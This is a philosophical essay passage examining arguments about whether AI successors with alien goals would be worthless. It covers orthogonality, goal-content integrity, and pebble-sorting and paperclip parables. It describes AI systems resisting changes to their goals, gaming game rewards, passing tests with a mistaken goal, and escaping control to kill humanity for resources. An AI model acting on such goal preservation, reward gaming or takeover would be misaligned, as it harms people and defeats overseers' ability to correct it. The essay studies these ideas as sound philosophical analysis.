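Cosmopolitans may object to step 2. If caring about all minds means no longer ranking one's own ways above theirs, it seems odd to call an alien's chosen future worthless. Soares and Bensinger raise this objection in the 2022 essay and answer that cosmopolitanism is neither indifference between outcomes nor an average of all possible goals.

A cosmopolitan still prefers some futures to others. Soares and Bensinger say she should be more pleased to hear that a friendly, varied and sentient alien people will fill a galaxy with its civilisation than to hear that a paperclip maximizer will get the galaxy. Someone equally content with both would not be more generous than she is, because anyone who wants minds to flourish must prefer futures in which they do. In the discussion under the essay, one participant noted that embracing every difference in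 values seems to amount to having no preferences.

Averaging also fails because for every possible mind that wants as many paperclips as possible, there is another that wants as few as possible. If both get equal weight, their wishes cancel out, so an average over all possible goals would not favour any future. An average over nearby minds would favour some futures, but it would count whatever those minds wanted, including the ant-people's wish to wipe out the Fuzzies, which Soares would oppose.

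Soares and Bensinger argue that a future must meet many separate conditions to be good by cosmopolitan standards, and that a goal can fail to meet them. On the essay's scale for grading futures, a "pretty good" future is at least as good as one filled with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022. A universe of molecular squiggles, with little or no experience in it, falls below that grade, but they count it as no worse than an empty universe, which is what they mean by calling such a future nearly worthless. It is a disaster because everything that might have existed instead is lost, and because any people who were in the way die.

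Critics may object that this ranking is merely human, and Soares and Bensinger agree that it is. They don't believe in a value system that holds independently of any mind's point of view. Soares writes of the cosmopolitan dream that "it's written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars". They say that explorers who found a pile of sand that happened to spell out goals in Morse code would have no reason to adopt those goals. But people's values don't have to be about people. A human can sincerely oppose favouring humans, just as a citizen can sincerely oppose nationalism.

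Some of his readers doubted that this dream has any special standing. One thought that wanting good experiences to spread through the universe was only a few degrees more abstract than preferring chocolate to vanilla. Another, a self-described "human-centric carbon chauvinist", asked why selfish desires should count for less than broad ones. Neither objection defeats step 2, which is only a claim about what a future would be worth to someone who cares about all minds. But step 2 gives people no reason to care about all minds if they don't already, and those people would need some other reason to object to the paperclips.

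### Who thinks any smart successor would be good

In the 2023 discussion with Christiano under his post, Soares said that people commonly make the mistake of thinking that whatever AIs decide to do will be good as long as they are smart when they decide it. He called Sutton a glaring example and said that Hanson makes the same mistake. He guessed that such people assume AIs will care broadly about other minds, and said that if he believed this too, he would be much more willing to speed up AI development.

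Christiano replied that Soares either didn't understand Sutton and Hanson very well or was choosing not to engage with the important parts of their position. He also thought Hanson hardly understood Soares. Soares asked Christiano for a better paraphrase, and thought it more likely than not that Sutton would accept some version of the claim that it would be fine for AIs to kill us if they chose to.

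In Christiano's restatement, humans and AIs probably want different things, and from the human point of view it would be better if humans determined what the universe contains. But people shouldn't be willing to make huge sacrifices for this, or try to create a society in which AIs are slaves forever. One reason he gives is the reversal argument, that we should treat AIs as we would want to be treated if they had made us. He also points out that people today benefit from past changes in values. Their ancestors were open to these changes, perhaps because they had no choice, and would sometimes have preferred to prevent them. He adds that the paperclip story stops being persuasive if listeners imagine goals that are strange but not sterile.

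Someone who holds this position has already accepted step 3, because if human control might be better, then a smart successor's goals can be worse than ours. Christiano reported that when he asked Sutton about this, Sutton agreed that, other things being equal, it would be better to hand over to human uploads (people whose minds run on computers) than to powerful AI. This fits Sutton's remark to Patel that some possible successions are bad. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes an earlier piece in which Christiano described people who feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He wrote that even these people agree it would be a problem to turn the universe over to a paperclip maximizer.

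Soares called the restatement a fine summary, probably better than he could have written, and said the reversal argument was one part he hadn't had. That argument seems to fit Sutton well. Christiano was reporting a private conversation, but Sutton has also said publicly that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be wrong.

The restatement fits Hanson less well. Carlsmith reads him as accusing people who worry about AI of prejudice and of seeking too much control over the values that steer the future. Christiano includes the second charge but leaves out Hanson's prediction that AIs will inherit a great deal from humanity. One reader of Soares's post understood Hanson to think that any descendants of ours who spread to the stars will be doing complex and valuable things. If that reading is right, Hanson is closer to the view Soares attributed to him than Christiano allowed. But his view would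 be a forecast about our descendants, which conflicts more with step 4 than with step 3.

Other people may well hold the cruder view. Soares says he wrote the post because, whenever he argued that AI must share our values, people asked him what was so great about human values. If someone asks this because they assume every smart mind will care about others, the parables are a fair reply.

Another commenter complained that the post seemed to attack "weak men", or feeble versions of an opposing view. The commenter agreed that AIs probably won't get cosmopolitan values automatically, but thought it hard to rule out that they could get them with little effort. Soares guessed that the commenter suspected him of planning to defend the modest claim that AIs won't get these values automatically, then later rely on the bolder claim that instilling them takes more than a little effort. He said that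 he was making only the modest claim.

These two claims roughly match steps 3 and 4. If cosmopolitan values arose automatically, every sufficiently capable AI would have them, and one exception would refute that. But a parable contains no information about how much work developers would have to do to give an AI these values. Soares says in the post that he doesn't think we are on track to build AIs that care as we do, but also that he won't spend much time arguing for his position.

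### What the stories leave out

The position Christiano describes depends on what would be lost by keeping humans in control, and on what else people could do. The parables contain very little about either. In the paperclip story, people could prevent the disaster and lose only some paperclips. The pebble story comes closer to addressing what would be lost, because the Heap Relativists plan to control AIs with bombs. Yudkowsky treats this as comedy, and none of his characters asks whether the machines would mind. But the bombs resemble what Sutton seems to fear. Christiano thinks Sutton finds alignment researchers' plans morally horrifying because he expects them to lead to an attempted slave society rather than a few decades of slower progress.

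A made-up example shows how much these omissions matter. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, minus 30 for the wrongs done to AIs and the benefits delayed by keeping control, which leaves 70. Suppose a future under an AI successor is worth 80, or nothing if the successor has a worthless goal. Handing over control is then better if the chance of a worthless goal is below 12.5%, because 87.5% of 80 is 70. If we subtract 60 instead of 30, handing over is better whenever that chance is below 50%. The parables can stop someone from assuming that the chance must be zero, but they don't help anyone estimate it or the other numbers. People who think slavery is wrong whatever its benefits would reject the calculation because it allows benefits to outweigh slavery.

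Opponents of succession can answer that nobody has to choose between enslaving AIs and giving them the future. Byrnes, for example, suggests building AI that cares about people. The claim that engineers can do this also needs evidence from outside the stories.

Christiano explained the position but did not fully share it. He puts the probability that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50% and thinks people should try hard to avoid one. Even without those deaths, he says, a takeover would be a serious and irreversible decision, and probably a mistake. So a person can think the parables misrepresent Sutton and still oppose handing control to AI.

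### Yudkowsky's warning about fiction

Yudkowsky had warned against treating stories as evidence before he wrote about the Pebblesorters. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They treat these stories more like historical cases than prophecies, as though the war in *The Terminator* had really happened on another planet and might happen again here. He once caught himself doing this. When someone drew a conclusion about brain implants from a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character didn't exist.

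His main reason is that a novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can express uncertainty by spreading probability over many. He illustrates the difference with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but people give the combined details a short name and discuss them as if they were a single possibility.

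Yudkowsky also argues that people who start from a film skip most of the work of forecasting. He treats the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so a forecaster would have to pick this one out of about 2¹⁰⁰. Nearly all the evidence would be needed to justify considering it, and only a little more to confirm it. The same is true of the idea that AI will fill the universe with paperclips. Step 4 could be far more probable, because it covers every goal that would leave the future nearly worthless. But naming one of those goals doesn't show that they are likely, so anyone who defends step 4 has to explain why they are.

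The warning clearly applies to anyone who expects AI to kill everybody because the paperclip maximizer did. It also applies to stereotyping, which is easier to miss. Yudkowsky describes viewers who see a few Borg, the cold half-machine people in *Star Trek*, and then expect anyone with a brain implant to be cold too. Someone who has heard about paperclips, squiggles and puppet shows may form a similar stereotype of AI. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that this has happened among effective altruists, a movement of people who look for the most effective ways to do good. According to the paper, the image of the paperclip maximizer is probably a major reason many of them expect almost no value from unaligned AI. The evidence offered is the author's own Twitter poll, which is weak support for the claim.

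Yudkowsky mentions a related mistake, arguing from imaginary evidence. His example is someone who claims to be proved right by the pot of gold that anyone would find at the end of the rainbow. People make this mistake with the ant parable if they treat the drones' lack of concern for humans as evidence, since Soares wrote the drones that way. The parable can show that a mind could understand us without caring about us, but not how often this would happen.

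Optimists can make the same mistakes. Some dismiss the risk because they think nobody would build a paperclip machine, but they are also treating the story as a forecast. Others may expect friendly AIs because of science fiction, which is no better evidence than the paperclip stories.

The warning does not rule out using a parable as a counterexample, since this involves no claim about how common such minds are. Yudkowsky also did not think it ruled out moral argument through fiction, which he defended in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009) after a reader of *Three Worlds Collide* said that their growing agreement with him felt like a sign of manipulation. Hanson had similar doubts, pointing out that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can shift them by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. He preferred the explicit arguments of academic philosophers,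 which leave less room for sneaky persuasion.

Yudkowsky answered that he had set out his explicit arguments before publishing the story and had made the Superhappies' case as attractive as he could. One commenter agreed that their case was attractive but objected that their ending was a short, dull account of how horrible everyone found humanity's future, while the other ending was longer and much more exciting. Yudkowsky also thought that abstract argument is easier to abuse than fiction, because anyone can write that slavery is good for the slave, but it is harder to write a believable story in which it is.

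He considered *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel, a valid argument against slavery because it made readers feel what enslaved people suffered. But he added that if those people had no experiences, the novel would have deceived everyone it moved. The stories about successors can mislead in the opposite way. Listeners who are appalled by puppet shows that nobody watches have learned something about their own values. If they then feel the same about a real AI whose galaxies would be full of minds enjoying themselves, the story has misled them about the facts.

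Yudkowsky's account of the dispute as a difference in empirical predictions therefore needs one correction. The theorists in his article predict that anyone who really understood a paperclip maximizer's universe would be horrified. If Christiano is right about people who would welcome AI successors, most of them would accept that prediction but disagree with the theorists about whether training would produce an AI anything like a paperclip maximizer.

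## Checking whether a highly intelligent mind could keep an arbitrary goal

Most of the stories assume that a highly intelligent mind can have a goal that seems silly to us. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee good goals. If it did, Biko's machine would eventually give up heaps of 91, and a paperclip maximizer would lose interest in paperclips. Philosophers were arguing about similar creatures long before anyone applied the question to AI, and some still think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to see what is worth wanting.

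### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He compares intelligence and final goals to two axes of a graph that are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, where each point is a possible agent. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another that calculates the decimal places of pi forever.

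By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This doesn't include choosing good ends, which many people would require before calling someone wise. The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a superintelligence that wants paperclips.

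People use the thesis to support three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that a highly intelligent mind with an arbitrary goal is possible. The second is that such a mind would be stable, meaning that it would keep its goal as it learned more and became able to rewrite itself. The third is that such a mind is likely, given how people build AI. The first claim is enough to show that capability alone doesn't make a successor good. A universe of paperclips also requires stability, because the machine would have to keep its goal long enough to make them.

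*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for sliding from "possible" to "likely" or even "almost certain". The name may encourage this, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In the post's poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible, though an early comment may have influenced them. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that people who say they accept the thesis may be accepting different things.

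Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard. The post describes several ways arbitrary goals could be possible but rare. For example, an AI might be unable to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility.

### Older cases

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason finds out what is true and which means will work, but only the passions, his word for desires and emotions, supply ends. He thought a desire doesn't describe anything, so it can't be true or false. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort. He allowed that people can call a desire unreasonable if it depends on a mistake,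 as when someone wants a fruit because they wrongly believe it tastes good.

If Hume was right, an AI could know every fact and still not act unless it also had a desire. Bostrom uses this against the idea that a very intelligent mind would acquire beliefs that force good motives on it. But he says the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An AI might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also work so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

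In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined a case closer to the alien parables, in which intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth without the slightest concern for human life or happiness. They have no reason to avoid an action just because it would injure one of us. Harman thought we would resist them and regard them as dreadful enemies. But he thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us, because telling someone what he ought to do presupposes that he has motives the advice could appeal to, and these beings have no such motives. Harman's point was about moral language. He assumed without argument that such beings could exist, and saw no conflict between their being clever enough to cross space and their indifference to humans.

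A reader might find Hume's and Harman's characters wicked but not confused. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a preference that looks irrational even though it harms only the man who has it. The man cares greatly about his future pleasure and pain, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, and he knows that he is the one who will suffer. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and that theories that base all of a person's reasons on what the person wants cannot explain why.

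The philosopher Sharon Street defended such people in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She calls them ideally coherent eccentrics because their values are perfectly consistent but wildly different from ours. On her view, called constructivism, a creature's reasons come from its own values. If those values are consistent and the creature has its facts right, there is no further standard by which it is wrong. She thinks the Tuesday man seems crazy mainly because readers don't imagine him in enough detail.

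In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell, a philosopher who sides with Parfit, describes two ways Street fills in the story. In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday trying to undo the plans he made on Monday, rather like two people fighting over one body. In the other, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street names this man Indy and supposes that evolution gave him a regular cycle in which he becomes detached from pain, like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals. If Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, he has a good reason to book his operations for that day.

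Chappell replies that Street has changed the example. If Tuesday pain feels different to Indy, he may be responding to the feeling and not to the day. Chappell therefore offers him a choice. A machine can give him moderate suffering on Wednesday, or intense suffering on Tuesday while tricking him into believing it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems sane. This is a good objection to Street's claim that Indy is reasonable. But Chappell assumes that somebody could choose Tuesday knowing exactly what it involved, and that is all the orthogonality thesis requires. As Bostrom says, Parfit's man might plan impeccably and so count as highly intelligent, whether or not he is fully rational.

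Street's view is less comfortable when the eccentric is cruel. Philosophers often imagine a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to torture people. A commenter on *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), a blog post about Street's work, says that Street seems to separate moral reasons from reasons in general. If so, we could call this Caligula evil while admitting that he has no reason to stop. Parfit's followers find that hard to accept, but they don't expect him to stop either.

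### The case for better goals

Someone who distrusts these examples can argue from mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would need to know a good deal of mathematics, including truths that nobody can see or touch. If there are also moral truths, a mind that could work out calculus could presumably work out that suffering is bad and that paperclips don't matter, and it would then act accordingly. On this view, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is conceivable but unlikely, like a great mathematician who never notices that 91 is 7 × 13.

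In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who fear AI use "intelligence" in two senses. The usual argument for existential risk combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if read charitably. But they argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape our control, and this covers everything human thinking covers and more. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal and never questions the goal. The best chess and Go programs have a lot of instrumental intelligence and threaten nobody. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

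They then consider what happens if both premises are about general intelligence. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about this goal and give it up. People reflect on their goals, revise them, and act on the revisions. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a mind that far surpasses ours from doing the same.

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* considers their argument together with one from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally depend on each other, and cites research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, minds that become highly intelligent will normally become morally sensitive in the process, and engineers could not easily remove that sensitivity without damaging the intelligence. He doesn't claim that every superintelligence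 would have to be moral.

Dung answers that both confuse an ability with a goal. A superintelligence might give better answers than any human to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, without wanting to act on its conclusions. This seems right about Müller and Cannon, who argue from what a superintelligence would be able to do. It works less well against Railton, because learning to respond to other people's suffering may include learning to care about it. But Railton's suggestion is mainly about what is likely, and only evidence about how minds learn could settle it.

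### Why a mind might keep its goal

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes might, but doubts that this would often lead it to change the goal. For example, a paperclip maximizer might consider devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce, because it has no other standard. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal.

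Bostrom had called this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to prevent changes. He also listed exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because others will reward the change. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. It might also drop part of its goal if that part takes up storage space and will almost certainly never matter.

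In an odder example from Häggström, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a pile of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maximizer rewrites its goal, but only because doing so produces more paperclips, and an argument about the value of ecosystems would have had no effect.

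The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, and that its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is a little circular. It assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which his critics doubt.

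The obvious evidence for the critics is that people question their deepest aims and sometimes abandon them, seemingly without judging them by some further fixed goal. Dung offers two replies. Perhaps the final goals of humans are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. Or perhaps humans differ from AIs, whose goals may come from a process separate from their reasoning. The first reply defines human final goals very narrowly. A hunger striker still wants food, but few people would say that food is her ultimate aim in life.

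Häggström and Bostrom suggest another explanation, that people let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. Häggström contrasts a person who tries out one purpose after another with a machine that knows precisely what it wants. He says the closest human match to the machine is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother. If this explanation is correct, the argument for stability works best for a mind with one definite goal that it can inspect and protect. A successor with a jumble of vague aims might change a great deal. That is no particular reason for hope, since it could drift away from good aims as well as towards them.

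### What moral truths would have to do

Häggström thinks his argument could still fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer will give up paperclips, unless morality happens to require them. If the first two conditions hold but the third doesn't, the maximizer can reply "Yes, but so what" to every moral truth it discovers. Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks it lowers the danger from AI without removing it.

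None of these ideas is unusual among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it, and about 45% favoured the opposite view. The figures don't show how many specialists accept both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be as small as 7%, and Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither. Even if an AI did have a moral motive, a stronger motive might override it.

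Dung therefore grants his opponents the strong version, on which sincere moral judgement always motivates, but he thinks they misunderstand what it implies. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics might be like this. They say that when she calls an action wrong, she isn't making a real moral judgement, perhaps because she is only reporting what other people call wrong. They could say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, so their view doesn't rule out such a machine.

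A realist can answer that a mind without real moral judgements lacks some knowledge and so isn't superintelligent. That may be a reasonable way to use the word, but the realist then has to show that lacking this knowledge would stop the machine from planning, inventing things or defeating its opponents. Bostrom similarly argues that even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be powerful enough to take over.

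Dung finds some practical support for the thesis in reinforcement learning. Engineers can choose almost any reward, even a game score, and train a system to become excellent at earning it. Some systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended, and getting better at this didn't lead them to a more sensible aim. But game-playing systems are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce a mind that is good at nearly every complicated task in the real world. Researchers also disagree about how far a reward determines what a trained AI wants for its own sake.

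Moral truths might also be worse for humans than people hope. Bostrom discusses the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, whoever feels it. If so, a superintelligence that acted on moral truth would turn us into hedonium, meaning matter arranged to feel the most pleasure per kilogram and second, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Müller and Cannon say that if morality did call for human extinction, calling extinction a "risk" would go against the spirit of the word. But anyone who welcomes AI successors because they will discover what is right should be prepared to accept whatever they discover.

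There are also possibilities between the Tall Order and complete freedom of goals. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, with the idea of tracing a mind's goal as the mind reflects and changes. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the mind could settle on almost any goal. Under the Tall Order, all minds end up with the same one. Or there might be a limited number of final goals, some much better than others, and which one a mind reached would depend on the goal it started with.

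A person can believe in moral truth and still accept that a superintelligence might never be guided by it, because the judgements a mind starts with can affect where its reasoning leads. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell defends moral knowledge against Street partly by appealing to wide reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting one's principles and judgements about cases until they support each other. People who use this method begin with judgements they already find plausible, such as that agony is bad. A mind that began with the judgement that paperclips are good could adjust its beliefs just as carefully and end up valuing paperclips more consistently.

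### Knowing what "correct" means

The pebble story prompted a simpler objection that doesn't depend on any theory of ethics. One early reader pointed out that a superintelligent AI would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about prime numbers, even if they had never noticed it. If they built it to make "correct" heaps, it certainly wouldn't make heaps of 8, 9 or 1957. The reader concluded that people who build an AI able to communicate with them will give it a morality like their own without even trying.

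The first part of this is surely true. A machine that could study every heap the Pebblesorters had built or scattered would find the pattern almost at once. It could also explain why placing a heap of 19 pebbles next to a heap of 103 had ended a war.

Another reader replied that the objector could himself tell that a heap of 8 is incorrect by the Pebblesorters' standard. He asked whether the objector would now spend his life sorting pebbles into prime heaps or go on worrying about humans. Nobody who learns what "correct" means in the story feels any urge to scatter a heap of 8. They have learned a fact about the Pebblesorters, but they still care about the same things as before. A third reader described the fear about AI in the same way, saying that a superintelligence would know what we want but might not care.

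A mind knows a value if it can say what the value favours, but it holds the value only if it also acts for its sake. An anthropologist can know which foods a religion forbids and still eat them. Knowing a value can even help someone work against it, since a swindler who understands what his victims care about will cheat them more successfully. The Pebblesorters who expect Biko's machine to correct itself overlook the difference between knowing a value and holding it.

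The reply doesn't prove that a mind can know moral truths and remain unmoved, since a believer in the Tall Order will say that morality differs from pebble-sorting in this respect. But it answers readers who thought that a mind's understanding of people would be enough to move it.

### If the machine was built for correct heaps

The reader's objection was conditional on the Pebblesorters having built the AI to make correct heaps. If they succeed, its final goal is to follow whatever rule lies behind their considered judgements. It will work out the rule, settle every dispute about large heaps and refuse to build heaps of 1957. One reader imagined it recommending a heap of 108,301, which is prime, while legislatures argued for a decade about whether such a strange heap could be correct. The Pebblesorters might well distrust their machine even when it was doing exactly what they wanted.

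The objection therefore holds in a limited form. Intelligence can't make a mind want to do what its makers really mean, but if the mind already wants to, greater intelligence will help it do so, even if the makers can't state their own rule.

Building in the wish is also harder than it sounds. Suppose the Pebblesorters train a machine by showing it every heap from 2 to 120 pebbles, each with the right verdict, hoping it will come to value primes. Another rule also fits every example, which is to accept 2, 3, 5 and 7 and any larger number that none of them divides. The two rules first differ at 121, which is 11 × 11. A machine that had learned the second rule as its final goal would pass every test its makers had given it. It would then build heaps of 121 and take the wrong side in the war over 1957, which is 19 × 103, because neither factor is on its list.

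Making this machine more intelligent would not correct it. It would soon realise that its makers had meant primes and understand how the mistake had happened, but it would keep making heaps of 121, just as we keep ignoring heaps of 8. The pebble story can't show whether training on human examples tends to produce near misses like this, or how much they would matter.

Someone who knew about primes could at least have warned the Pebblesorters to test heaps of 121. Another reader illustrated this advantage with a dialogue in which an elder insists that the AI must make correct heaps because it is so easy to see which heaps are correct. The elder is confident only because the answer feels obvious to him, whereas an outsider who knows that correct heaps are prime can check whether a heap is correct. Nobody has stated a rule for human values that is nearly as short, so people who are sure that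 a superintelligence would share those values are closer to the elder's position.

A machine that made only correct heaps would please only the Pebblesorters. Another reader observed that it would break up our planet to make a prime-numbered heap of rubble.

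## Checking which details of the stories produce the reaction

The second step of the argument is that if a superintelligence devoted the future to certain goals, such as making heaps of 91, that future would be worth little, even to a person who cares about all minds. This claim rests mostly on how people react to the stories. But the paperclip story combines a dull product, a maker that probably feels nothing, and the death of everyone on Earth, so a listener who recoils may not know which of these caused the reaction.

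Hofstadter and Dennett's test for such cases was to change one detail at a time, and they tried it on Searle's Chinese Room. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* recounts that they found at least five details to change: what the system is made of, how accurate its computation is, how large it is, what sort of being works inside the room, and how fast that being works. Each change gave a slightly different story and suggested a different moral. They advised readers to distrust a story's conclusion if its oversimplifications were producing the reaction, rather than only removing distractions.

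Small changes in wording can matter too. Hofstadter complained that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" made readers picture a program far smaller than the room would need. He misquoted the phrase in his commentary as "a few slips", and Searle protested furiously that this misrepresented his argument. Dennett thought the protest proved Hofstadter's point, because if such a tiny change can decide whether a thought experiment works, readers should treat it cautiously.

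People's reactions can reasonably change with the details of a story. It would make sense for them to object more if the sorters began to suffer, because suffering matters. But something would be wrong with their reaction if they disliked heaps of grey pebbles and welcomed heaps of brown ones. Varying the details shows which ones affect the reaction, but it takes further argument to show that they should, or that a real successor would have them.

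Yudkowsky's pebble story has no humans in it, so testing it this way requires a new version about succession. Suppose a laboratory builds a pebble-sorting machine, and the machine escapes. It kills all humans for their land and the matter in their bodies, and it never feels anything. Its only goal is to make more heaps, and it covers one planet after another with identical heaps of 91 grey pebbles. Few cosmopolitans would find anything to like in this future.

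### Giving the machine experiences

Now suppose the machine is sentient. It sees the grey of the pebbles and hears them click into place, but it neither likes nor dislikes anything.

This makes less difference than one might expect. The universe now has somebody in it, but nothing goes well or badly for them, so a person who judges lives by their pleasures and pains would still score this life at zero. Sentience could even make things worse. A machine that felt agony over every unsorted pebble would spend nearly its whole existence in misery, and a cosmopolitan would prefer the unfeeling machine. Soares and Bensinger make a similar point about aliens in their 2022 essay, where they expect both the best and the worst civilisations to belong to conscious species.

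Cosmopolitans want minds to have good lives and to get what they want. The unfeeling machine gets exactly what it wants, but utilitarians disagree about whether that counts. Hedonistic utilitarians care only about experiences, while preference utilitarians care about satisfying preferences. Matthew Barnett points out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that on the second view it shouldn't matter much whether an AI is conscious. So a strict preference utilitarian might think well of the grey heaps, though not of the massacre that made room for them. A cosmopolitan who finds that absurd cares about a mind's wishes only if the mind can feel, or only if the wishes meet some other condition.

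### Letting the sorters enjoy it

In the next version, the machine builds trillions of sorters, each of which feels deep satisfaction whenever the ninety-first pebble goes onto a heap. They are never bored or afraid. Only sentient beings can enjoy anything, so the fair comparison is with the machine that has experiences but doesn't care about them.

Barnett imagines a civilisation of paperclip makers who take conscious pleasure in their work, and he sees no contradiction in the idea. For a hedonistic utilitarian, adding that pleasure is enough to turn a worthless future into a splendid one. Barnett also says that a person's wish for a luxury wristwatch seems to him no worthier in itself than an AI's wish for a paperclip. In both cases, the value comes from the experience of getting the object.

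Others will say that contentment isn't enough if the goal is pointless. Philosophers were debating this well before anyone applied the question to whole galaxies. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. In *Good and Evil* (1970), the American philosopher Richard Taylor used Sisyphus as an example of a meaningless life, then changed the story in two ways. In the first version, the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds a beautiful temple with them. Taylor thought the work would then have a point, though one might still doubt that it was worth the trouble. In the second, the punishment is the same as in the myth, but the gods give Sisyphus a substance that fills him with an irrational desire to roll stones, so he spends eternity doing what he most wants to do.

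Taylor argues that we would have to regard this Sisyphus as happy. According to an Oxford University Press summary of the chapter, he also thinks that a life with no objective point can be far better than a meaningful one, if the pointless life absorbs the person living it and the meaningful one would bore them. By this standard, the contented sorters have very good lives.

Yet Taylor, in his *Philosophy Now* article *The Meaning of Life (III)*, says that lives have meaning only if they are creative. The happy Sisyphus creates nothing, so Taylor can keep both opinions only if a life can be both happy and meaningless. Yudkowsky's original Pebblesorters would pass the creativity test more easily, because some of their heaps were great works of art, while sorters who pile up identical grey pebbles would fail it.

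The British philosopher David Wiggins criticised Taylor in a 1976 lecture, *Truth, Invention and the Meaning of Life*. Taylor looks at human projects from outside, finds them about as pointless as rolling stones, and then says our desire to pursue them gives them all the meaning they need. Wiggins objected that people seldom treat their own aims as impulses they just happen to have. They compare their aims and look for reasons, and often they could not carry on unless they thought they had found some. If Sisyphus sees his wish to roll stones as the effect of a drug, it will feel more like a compulsion than a purpose. If he believes rolling stones is worthwhile in itself, he is wrong by Taylor's own account. Wiggins also described a pig farmer who buys land to grow corn to feed pigs, so that he can buy more land to grow more corn to feed more pigs. It is hard to say what the farmer's work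 is for, even though he gets everything he wants.

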